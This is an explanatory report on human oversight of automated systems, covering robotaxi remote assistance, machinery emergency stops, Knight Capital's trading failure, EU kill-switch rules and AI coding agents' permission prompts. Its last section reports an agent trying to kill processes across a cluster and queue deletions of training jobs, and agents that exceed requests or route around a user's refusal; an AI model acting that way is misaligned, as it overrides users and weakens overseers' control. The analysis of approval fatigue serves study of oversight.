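In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. One, May Mobility, replied that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves and that companies' figures are not comparable. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a regulator needs to know how often each company's assistants intervene to judge whether it has enough of them.

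Markey's report also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. About half work overseas, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo gives the median one-way delay between car and assistant as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250.

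Such delays matter a great deal when someone is steering a car remotely. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph. The delay matters much less when staff are answering a request from a stationary car. During the blackout, an extra tenth of a second was trivial compared with waits of several minutes. It matters more whether someone in the Philippines knows American road rules well enough, which Waymo's figures on delay do not show.

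Wrong advice from a remote assistant can be more dangerous than late advice. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore unsafe suggestions. Markey's report contrasts their answers with a 2026 NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

The report raises, but does not settle, whether the assistant had a US licence and whether the car's images arrived late. Whatever caused the mistake, the case exposes a weakness in letting the software check the advice. A car's sensors can detect that a suggested path leads into a wall. But if the software requests a person's view of the scene because its own reading is uncertain, it may have no independent way to detect a wrong answer.

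### A queue of 1,500 requests

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent during the blackout or how long each took to answer, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 1,500 requests arrive together, each takes 90 seconds, and all 70 assistants work on them without a break:

1,500 × 90 ÷ 70 ≈ 1,929 seconds, or about 32 minutes.

An average request would take about 17 minutes to clear. This assumes that each car sends only one request, that all requests take equally long, and that the assistants ignore cars in every other city, which they could not do in practice. But the real requests came in over several hours, so the backlog at any moment may have been much smaller.

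The same assumptions help explain how a service can work for hours and then fail suddenly. Each assistant can handle 40 requests an hour, so 70 can handle 2,800. If 2,700 requests arrive every hour at a steady rate, waits stay short. If 3,500 arrive, 700 are still waiting after an hour, and the next car to join the queue waits 15 minutes. The queue keeps growing until the surge ends or the company takes cars off the road.

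The table shows how different changes would affect the original example.

| Situation | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|
| 1,500 requests, 70 assistants | 32 minutes |
| Half the assistants are busy with other cities | 64 minutes |
| Waymo doubles the number of assistants to 140 | 16 minutes |
| Cars send a quarter as many requests | 8 minutes |

Hiring more assistants would shorten the wait but could not eliminate it. To start work on all 1,500 requests within 30 seconds, Waymo would need 1,500 assistants, because each would still be busy with a first request when the 30 seconds ran out. No company is likely to employ that many people when they would be idle on ordinary nights.

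The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so releasing a car at the back of a jam would not help until the one in front had moved. He suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

### Making the cars ask less often

Waymo made several changes after the blackout. An internal alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Cooper said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added.

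When cars send fewer requests, humans have less control over each crossing. If a car misjudges a dark junction, there may no longer be an assistant to notice. Marking a district also affects every car in it, so one mistaken decision could make a whole fleet proceed too readily.

But a person who must approve hundreds of nearly identical crossings may do little more than press a button. If the cars can handle most dark signals themselves, sending fewer requests leaves the assistants free to deal with a car that can't proceed on its own or a fire engine that can't get through. People still exercise control in advance by deciding when the blackout setting applies and what the cars may do under it.

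The change therefore probably improves control overall, as long as the confirmations rarely prevented a mistake. Waymo could test this by publishing how often assistants told a car not to cross, and how often they were right. The 7,000 crossings are not enough to show it, because assistants confirmed some of them, so they don't show how the cars behave alone. Even if none ended in a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence.

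Waymo could also use the new alert to limit the number of cars on the road, because a car that parks before it reaches a dark signal does not need an assistant to approve the crossing. If Waymo had begun withdrawing cars from the affected area at 17:00 rather than 17:55, it might have prevented some of the later stops. Koopman recommended disaster drills with city officials, which would test whether someone at the company has the authority to order a withdrawal early enough.

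### What California has required since July 2026

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that implement a state law passed in 2024, before the blackout. The table sets out the emergency provisions of the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which have applied to driverless cars since 1 July.

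| Subject | What the company must provide | What the provision leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds | How soon they must solve the problem |
| Voice link at the car | Emergency officials reach staff within 30 seconds | How soon the car must move |
| Exclusion zone | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | When the last car must be out |
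| Remote action | Staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs | Any time limit |
| Manual override | If a car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to stop or move the car | Whether every car must have one |

The company must issue its order within two minutes, but the cars may take longer to leave. The California DMV chose this wording deliberately. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed the definition of an exclusion zone to match the 2024 law after stakeholders objected that an earlier draft went beyond the law.

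The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), uses stricter wording, saying that any car already inside the zone "must exit", but it sets no deadline for leaving. A company can therefore meet the two-minute limit while firefighters are still waiting for a car stuck in traffic to move. Requiring companies to report when the last car left would give the DMV a better measure of whether the zone worked.

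The 30-second limit has a similar gap. It would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes a lot, but a quick answer is useful only if the person who answers can do something. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of operations at the San Francisco Fire Department, told the March hearing that remote staff are sometimes unable to move a stalled car. The regulation lists three forms of remote action joined by "or", so a company might argue that being able to immobilise a car is enough. That would not help when a stopped car is blocking a fire engine.

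The override provision allows firefighters to use an override if the car has one, but does not require manufacturers to install one. If a car has a steering wheel, a firefighter could get in and drive it away once the company allows it. Crews would depend more on remote staff if robotaxis had no wheel or pedals.

The DMV's deployment rules also set no deadline for answering requests for help from the cars themselves, although those requests caused the backlog in December. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had called for rules on how companies use remote assistance. The new rules do cover remote assistants' licences and training.

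Waymo has argued against a fixed response time for its passenger support staff, because the number of staff it needs will change as the fleet grows and the cars learn to handle more situations alone. The same argument would apply to remote assistants. It is a good objection to fixing the number of cars per assistant, but a weaker one to limiting how long a car may stand in a traffic lane, because a company could meet that limit by hiring people, improving the software or running fewer cars.

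### Penalties without fines

The deployment rules let the DMV reduce the number of cars, confine them to certain areas, roads or hours, or require a person on board. The DMV can also suspend or revoke the company's permit, but the rules do not provide for fines. It must normally give 30 days' notice before a suspension or revocation, but can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard.

Police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice does not itself impose a penalty.

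Losing part of its service could cost Waymo far more than a fine. But taking hundreds of cars off the road is a severe response to one unanswered call, so the DMV may reserve it for serious failures. A small automatic penalty for each late answer would be easier to apply consistently. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a San Francisco supervisor had proposed fines for cars that interfere with emergency operations. The city has little power over robotaxis, which state agencies regulate.

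### Evidence of compliance

No official figures on answer times or exclusion zones appear to be public for the period since July 2026. Companies must send the DMV quarterly reports on immobilised cars, and the first should cover July to September. These reports could show whether cars still get stuck, but the deployment rules do not require companies to report separately on how quickly staff answer emergency calls.

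The other evidence is indirect. San Francisco firefighters had filed at least 31 reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency operations since April 2025, according to the advocacy group GrowSF, which credits The Standard for the figure (*Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules*, 2026). GrowSF published the figure on 28 July, so nearly all the period it covers came before the new rules. In September, San Diego's council called for more safeguards after robotaxis had impeded first responders in the preceding months (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). This suggests the problem had continued, but it doesn't show whether companies were missing the 30-second limit.

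The CPUC approved a large expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December blackout. CPUC staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). But they had asked Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. This description shows that procedures exist, but only a drill or another blackout would test whether they can cope with a surge.

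The DMV has used its power to restrict a fleet. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways after the company's cars drove through construction zones. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) gives "imminent hazard" as the legal ground, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo had already kept its cars off freeways temporarily in May, after seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes.

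The department's order took the whole fleet off one type of road while the cars continued to work elsewhere. It did not depend on a remote assistant noticing each dangerous manoeuvre. But the department acted because of how the cars drove, so the case does not show what it would do about a company that answers firefighters too slowly.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law gives the remote person a more formal role. Since a 2021 amendment, the Road Traffic Act has required the keeper of a driverless vehicle to provide a "technical supervisor", a human who can deactivate the vehicle at any time. The supervisor does not have to watch it continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor the information needed to decide whether to approve it.

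The Act also specifies more clearly what a vehicle must do when no help is available. If it reaches the limits of its system or loses its radio link, it must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. The supervisor must then contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic without undue delay. Deactivation has the same result, so the supervisor's stop function includes a safe state, at least on paper.

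German law requires a driverless vehicle to check the remote person's instructions, as Waymo's software does. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stop safely. This requirement might not have prevented the school bus incident, because a vehicle that accepts a wrong account of the scene may not detect the danger.

| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Remote person's power | Immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as directed | Deactivate the vehicle; approve manoeuvres |
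| Where the car stops after a failure | Away from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable" | In the safest possible place |
| Deadline for responding | 30 seconds for emergency officials | Without undue delay |
| Cars per remote person | No limit in the deployment rules | No limit in the Act |

California's 30-second limit is easier to enforce than Germany's "without undue delay", because an inspector can time a telephone call. Germany's rule on where to stop deals more directly with cars that wait in traffic lanes. But if a blackout made hundreds of German vehicles stop at once, their supervisors could still face a queue like the one in San Francisco, and passengers would have to wait or walk even if every vehicle had parked safely at the kerb.

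## Emergency stops for robots and trading systems

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can be as dangerous as one that keeps driving. Most factory machines are easier to stop, because engineers can usually work out in advance how to halt them without hurting anyone. European law has long required emergency stops on machines, and since 2018 it has also required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

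### Cutting the power or braking first

The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then lose power | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and hold it in position | On |

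An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Category 0 is the simplest, but a heavy robot arm that loses power at full speed may leave its programmed path as its joints stop at different times. In a category 1 stop, the motors can keep the arm on its path, but the control system has to keep working until the arm stops.

A robot arm takes time to stop. Suppose it is moving at 2 metres a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and travels 0.4 metres in that time. If the sensor that detects people takes another 0.1 seconds to trigger the stop, someone walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The sensor therefore has to detect them at least 0.8 metres from the arm's furthest reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. If the factory then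 moved the sensor half a metre closer, the arm could still be moving when the person reached it.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that holds an engine block with a vacuum gripper may drop it when the power goes off. Designers can prevent this with a gripper held closed by springs, and with brakes that engage when they lose power.

A robot holding a person is harder to stop safely than one holding an engine block. If a robot is lifting a patient out of bed, brakes will keep the patient from falling but leave them hanging in the air, so carers need a way to lower them by hand. A powered exoskeleton has no single safe way to stop, because the wearer may collapse if its joints go limp mid-step and may topple over if they lock. A two-legged robot can fall on someone when it loses power. In 2025 an international group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots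 that have to balance actively.

Stopping a robot can also prolong an injury. If its arm has pinned a worker against a wall, the brakes will hold the arm there. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, therefore requires a way to move the arm without motor power.

The standard also covers people who have to work close to a moving robot. A technician who is teaching the robot a new movement holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, so a frightened person does not have to find a button. The robot's speed in this mode is normally limited to 250 millimetres a second. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on the force of any contact.

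### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". No moving part or object the machine is holding may fall or fly out. Where necessary, the stop must trigger a protective movement, such as rollers moving apart to free a hand.

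The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and resetting it must not restart the machine. If machines work together, the stop must also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor that feeds parts to a stopped robot. A power cut or lost network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from completing a stop.

The regulation allows manufacturers to omit the emergency stop only on hand-held or hand-guided portable machinery, and on machines where it would not reduce the risk because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor make special protective measures possible. These exceptions are much narrower than the AI Act's qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate", and an inspector can check whether a machine fits them.

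Emergency stops must also back up other safeguards, not replace them. Uber did the opposite in Tempe when it disabled automatic braking and relied on the operator. The regulation's ergonomics rules require designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the task Bainbridge thought people could not do.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for "self-evolving" machines, whose behaviour can change through machine learning. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn to stack boxes faster but not to ignore its speed limit near people.

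The regulation also requires that such a machine can be corrected "at all times" so that it stays safe. This resembles the wording that the European Parliament replaced with "when needed" in its 2020 draft. But the regulation does not specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly, so this requirement is harder to enforce than the limits on task and movement.

If machine learning performs a safety function, such as recognising a person in the robot's path, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment before selling the machine. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year in case the authorities ask for it.

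Under these rules, people control a machine mainly by setting limits beforehand, as the ICRC proposed for weapons. This is easier in a factory, where engineers can measure the space a robot moves in and keep people out of it.

### Supervising a machine from a distance

Some machines, such as driverless forklifts, travel around a site without an operator. Where relevant, the Machinery Regulation requires them to have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor. This function must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

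The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and safe state. The machine must still perform its own safety functions while carrying out these commands. It must also work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. If a supervisor starts a forklift without noticing a worker, the worker therefore still has other protection.

This part of the regulation allows the supervisor's controls to work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. This restriction is sensible for starting a forklift, but it also applies to stopping one. Read literally, it would require the remote stop to be disabled when a camera failed, which is when a supervisor might most want to use it. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the forklift stop automatically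 when the camera fails.

The regulation also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. If a network fault halted 200 forklifts in a warehouse, their supervisors could face a queue like Waymo's. But the forklifts would be on a private site, where the operator can keep people and other vehicles away.

### The 2027 start date and the 2026 amendment

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Products placed on the market under the old directive before that date can remain on sale.

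In July 2026 the European Union changed how the AI Act applies to machines but kept this date. It moved machinery to the part of the AI Act for products regulated by sector-specific laws, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to machines directly. Instead, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that this makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

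The requirements to be carried over include Article 14, so the AI Act's rules on overseers and stop functions should apply to machines. The list omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight. A factory's duty to train and staff its overseers would therefore have to come mainly from workplace safety law.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading system can do great damage in the time it takes people to find out what is wrong with it. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying most of its findings. The software followed fixed rules, but stopping it would have posed much the same problem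 if it had used AI.

Knight's order router divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders after filling the parent order.

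In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

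When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an internal account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

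Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Knight made more than half of the trades in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

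### Stopping before finding the cause

Knight's staff had far more time than a driver in an emergency, but they spent it trying to diagnose the fault. A worker can hit the emergency stop on a factory press without knowing why the press is malfunctioning. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a technician would have needed a lot of confidence to disconnect it without written authority.

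An automatic limit would have stopped the router faster. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to the router. Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. A limit that tight could also interrupt harmless trading, but at that rate even one set 100 times higher would have stopped the router in under two minutes.

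An SEC rule in force since 2011 already required brokers such as Knight to have controls that blocked erroneous orders, and required their chief executives to certify compliance every year. Knight's compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

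In October 2011 Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It took steps to prevent that particular error but missed the chance to check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

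### The EU duty to cancel all orders

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means they must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that they can cancel the faulty orders and leave the rest.

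*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button for all its systems, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders immediately. A firm would find it hard to meet this test if each of its trading desks had to agree before anyone could act.

Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to contact, at all times, the people who do. Regulators and trading venues must also be able to reach the staff who monitor trading, and the firm must periodically test its emergency contact channels. A similar requirement could have helped San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout.

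The regulation has further requirements that address most of what went wrong at Knight.

| Failure at Knight | EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation of the new code | A person chosen by senior management reviews each material change beforehand |
| Staff did not act on warnings | Alerts within five seconds of an event, and a process for acting on them |
| The router kept filling completed orders | A set number of repeated executions disables the system until a designated person re-enables it |
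| The position limit did not block orders | Automatic blocking of orders that threaten the firm's risk limits |
| Staff had no procedure for stopping the router | A policy on using the kill function and arrangements for shutdown, tested every year |

Firms must also stress-test their systems each year at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. The tests cover the kill function, which has to work when the firm's systems are busiest.

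Faster alerts alone might not have saved Knight, whose 97 emails arrived in real time. It matters more that someone competent reads the alerts and can act on them. The regulation requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders, and the firm must regularly evaluate the skills of the staff who manage its algorithms. It must employ a "sufficient number" of them, but the regulation leaves the number to the firm.

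The wording of Article 12 appears to be unchanged since it took effect on 3 January 2018. Better Regulation's legal database entry, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, lists no known changes, and ESMA was still applying the wider regulation in February 2026, in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing also states that a firm must be able to suspend an algorithm run by an outside supplier without the supplier's consent.

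According to the same briefing, the AI Act does not currently treat AI-based trading as high-risk. The Act's stop-function requirement therefore does not apply to it, but financial law requires traders who use AI to be able to stop it.

### Evidence of use and enforcement

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London stopped a trading algorithm, but only after it had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The trader had meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to the algorithm, which began selling it in small pieces. Prices briefly fell across several European markets before the trader cancelled the order.

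The trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. In 2024 British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million for failures in its systems and controls, and Germany's regulator fined a related company almost €13 million. These cases were mainly about the controls that should have rejected the order, because part of an order may already have gone through by the time someone cancels it.

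The 2022 crash also led ESMA and national regulators to examine how firms block erroneous orders. ESMA's briefing reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override by themselves. ESMA also expects firms to check the total of all child orders against the parent order, which is the check Power Peg had lost.

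Britain kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit. In 2025, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten trading firms, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. The review found better governance than in 2018 but material weaknesses in testing and compliance oversight. The law firm Reed Smith lists unclear ownership of trading controls and inconsistent testing records among the problems. Unclear ownership is a serious problem in an emergency because staff may not know who is allowed to stop trading.

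The regulator's response was fairly mild. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator used attestations with two firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it is meeting certain requirements. The review and the fines show that regulators inspect controls and punish poor ones. To test how well a kill function works, a regulator could also time a full cancellation during a drill and count the orders that would have gone through before it finished.

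### What cancelling orders leaves unresolved

Article 12 covers only unfilled orders. If Knight had cancelled its unfilled orders on 1 August, the router would have kept sending new ones. The firm would also have had to shut down the router, which the EU regulation covers separately in its business continuity rules.

Neither step would have undone the trades Knight had already made. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to unload most of its unwanted positions at whatever price it could get. Selling quickly would push prices down further, while waiting would expose the firm to losses if the market moved against it.

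Cancelling orders can increase a firm's risk. Suppose a firm has bought $50 million of shares and placed an order to sell matching futures, which would protect it if prices fell. If someone uses the kill function before the futures order goes through, the firm is left holding the shares without that protection. A 4% fall in the market would then cost it $2 million.

A sudden withdrawal can also hurt other traders. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning they make it easier for others to buy and sell. If several of them cancelled all their orders at once, investors could struggle to find anyone to trade with. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have "alternative arrangements" for managing their outstanding orders and positions. It does not specify these arrangements,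 which would be hard to define in advance because the right way to sell a position depends on the market that day.

An emergency stop is easier to legislate for a robot arm than for a trading system because the arm's manufacturer can choose a safe state and test it before selling the machine. An inspector can press the button, measure how far the arm travels and check that it still holds its load. A trading firm can cancel its open orders with a switch, but it can sell its shares only if someone else buys them. The law can therefore require the firm to cancel its orders immediately, but can require only a plan and people who can carry it out for the remaining positions. A robot lifting a patient also needs a plan and people to carry it out, because carers still have to get the patient down after the button stops the lift.

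## AI agents and frontier models: approvals, halts and the proposed Kill Switch Act

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug, and it would spend an hour reading files, changing code and running tests. The programmer can usually stop the agent at once but may be unable to undo what it has already done.

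Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which its coding agent tried to kill processes in about 2,000 places on a computing cluster. The agent also lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the screen would have had to spot them among everything else the agent was doing.

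### Approving 97% of requests

The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, in which the agent pauses until the user approves its next command. This can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, mostly about harmless commands. Researchers call it approval fatigue when people stop paying attention to these prompts.

Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. They look harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. By Anthropic's figures, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

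In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. For people with 750 sessions of experience, the figure was over 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, though the typical run still lasted 45 seconds.

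Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. If so, they have moved from in the loop to on the loop without giving up oversight. But the increase in interruptions may come partly from the change of method, because someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it.

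Prompts can also fail because they give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review had contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the user can't tell from the prompt whether to refuse. Because every report in the collection involved harm, these numbers do not measure how often approvals go wrong in general.

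*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. It also describes agents that did more than people had asked while staying within their permissions. When a user refuses a command, the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but if they objected to the aim, the refusal stops only one step and the agent keeps working towards the same result.

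### What 1,053 testers let through

Most of the commands may have been safe, so a 97% approval rate does not show that users are careless, just as the low override rate in Poland's job centres did not show that clerks were. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

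They refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automatic check that classifies each command as safe or risky blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures can be used to calculate how the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

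If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the check, the two together would have caught 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the share caught by about half a percentage point. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially when customers let its agent run longer. The announcement does not give the rate at which the check blocked safe commands. A false alarm should do less harm here than in radiology, though, since the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user.

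Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose the automatic check may have been doing different work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. If the check blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits the experiment if people concentrate better on a few important decisions than on hundreds of trivial ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they do, although a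 plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command does.

### How oversight may wear down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that fatigue is only part of the problem. It says that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way companies now build agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

Their argument starts with the workload of the user, who is expected to approve actions, check results and foresee side effects. Doing this well requires following the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it uses and the changes it has made, all of which the agent produces faster than anyone can read. So people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because they no longer write the code themselves,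 they also lose practice in the skill they need to check it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

Mitchell and colleagues point out a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate the next version of an agent. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If training rewards those approvals, the next version will produce more such summaries, making careful review even less likely.

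They propose changes to both the software and the workplace:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent groups related changes so that a person can review them together.
- Employers plant known errors and give overseers a break or retraining when they miss them.
- Staff regularly do the task without AI, and the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from its approval.

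The testers' falling refusal rate is good evidence of fatigue within a session. Lasting loss of skill is less certain, since the two colonoscopy studies disagreed and Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a potential one. Their workplace remedies suit a company that can rotate its staff, but a freelance programmer with one agent wants the work finished and is the only person available to check it. Planted errors also create a record of each employee's lapses, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge an employer could use in performance reviews.

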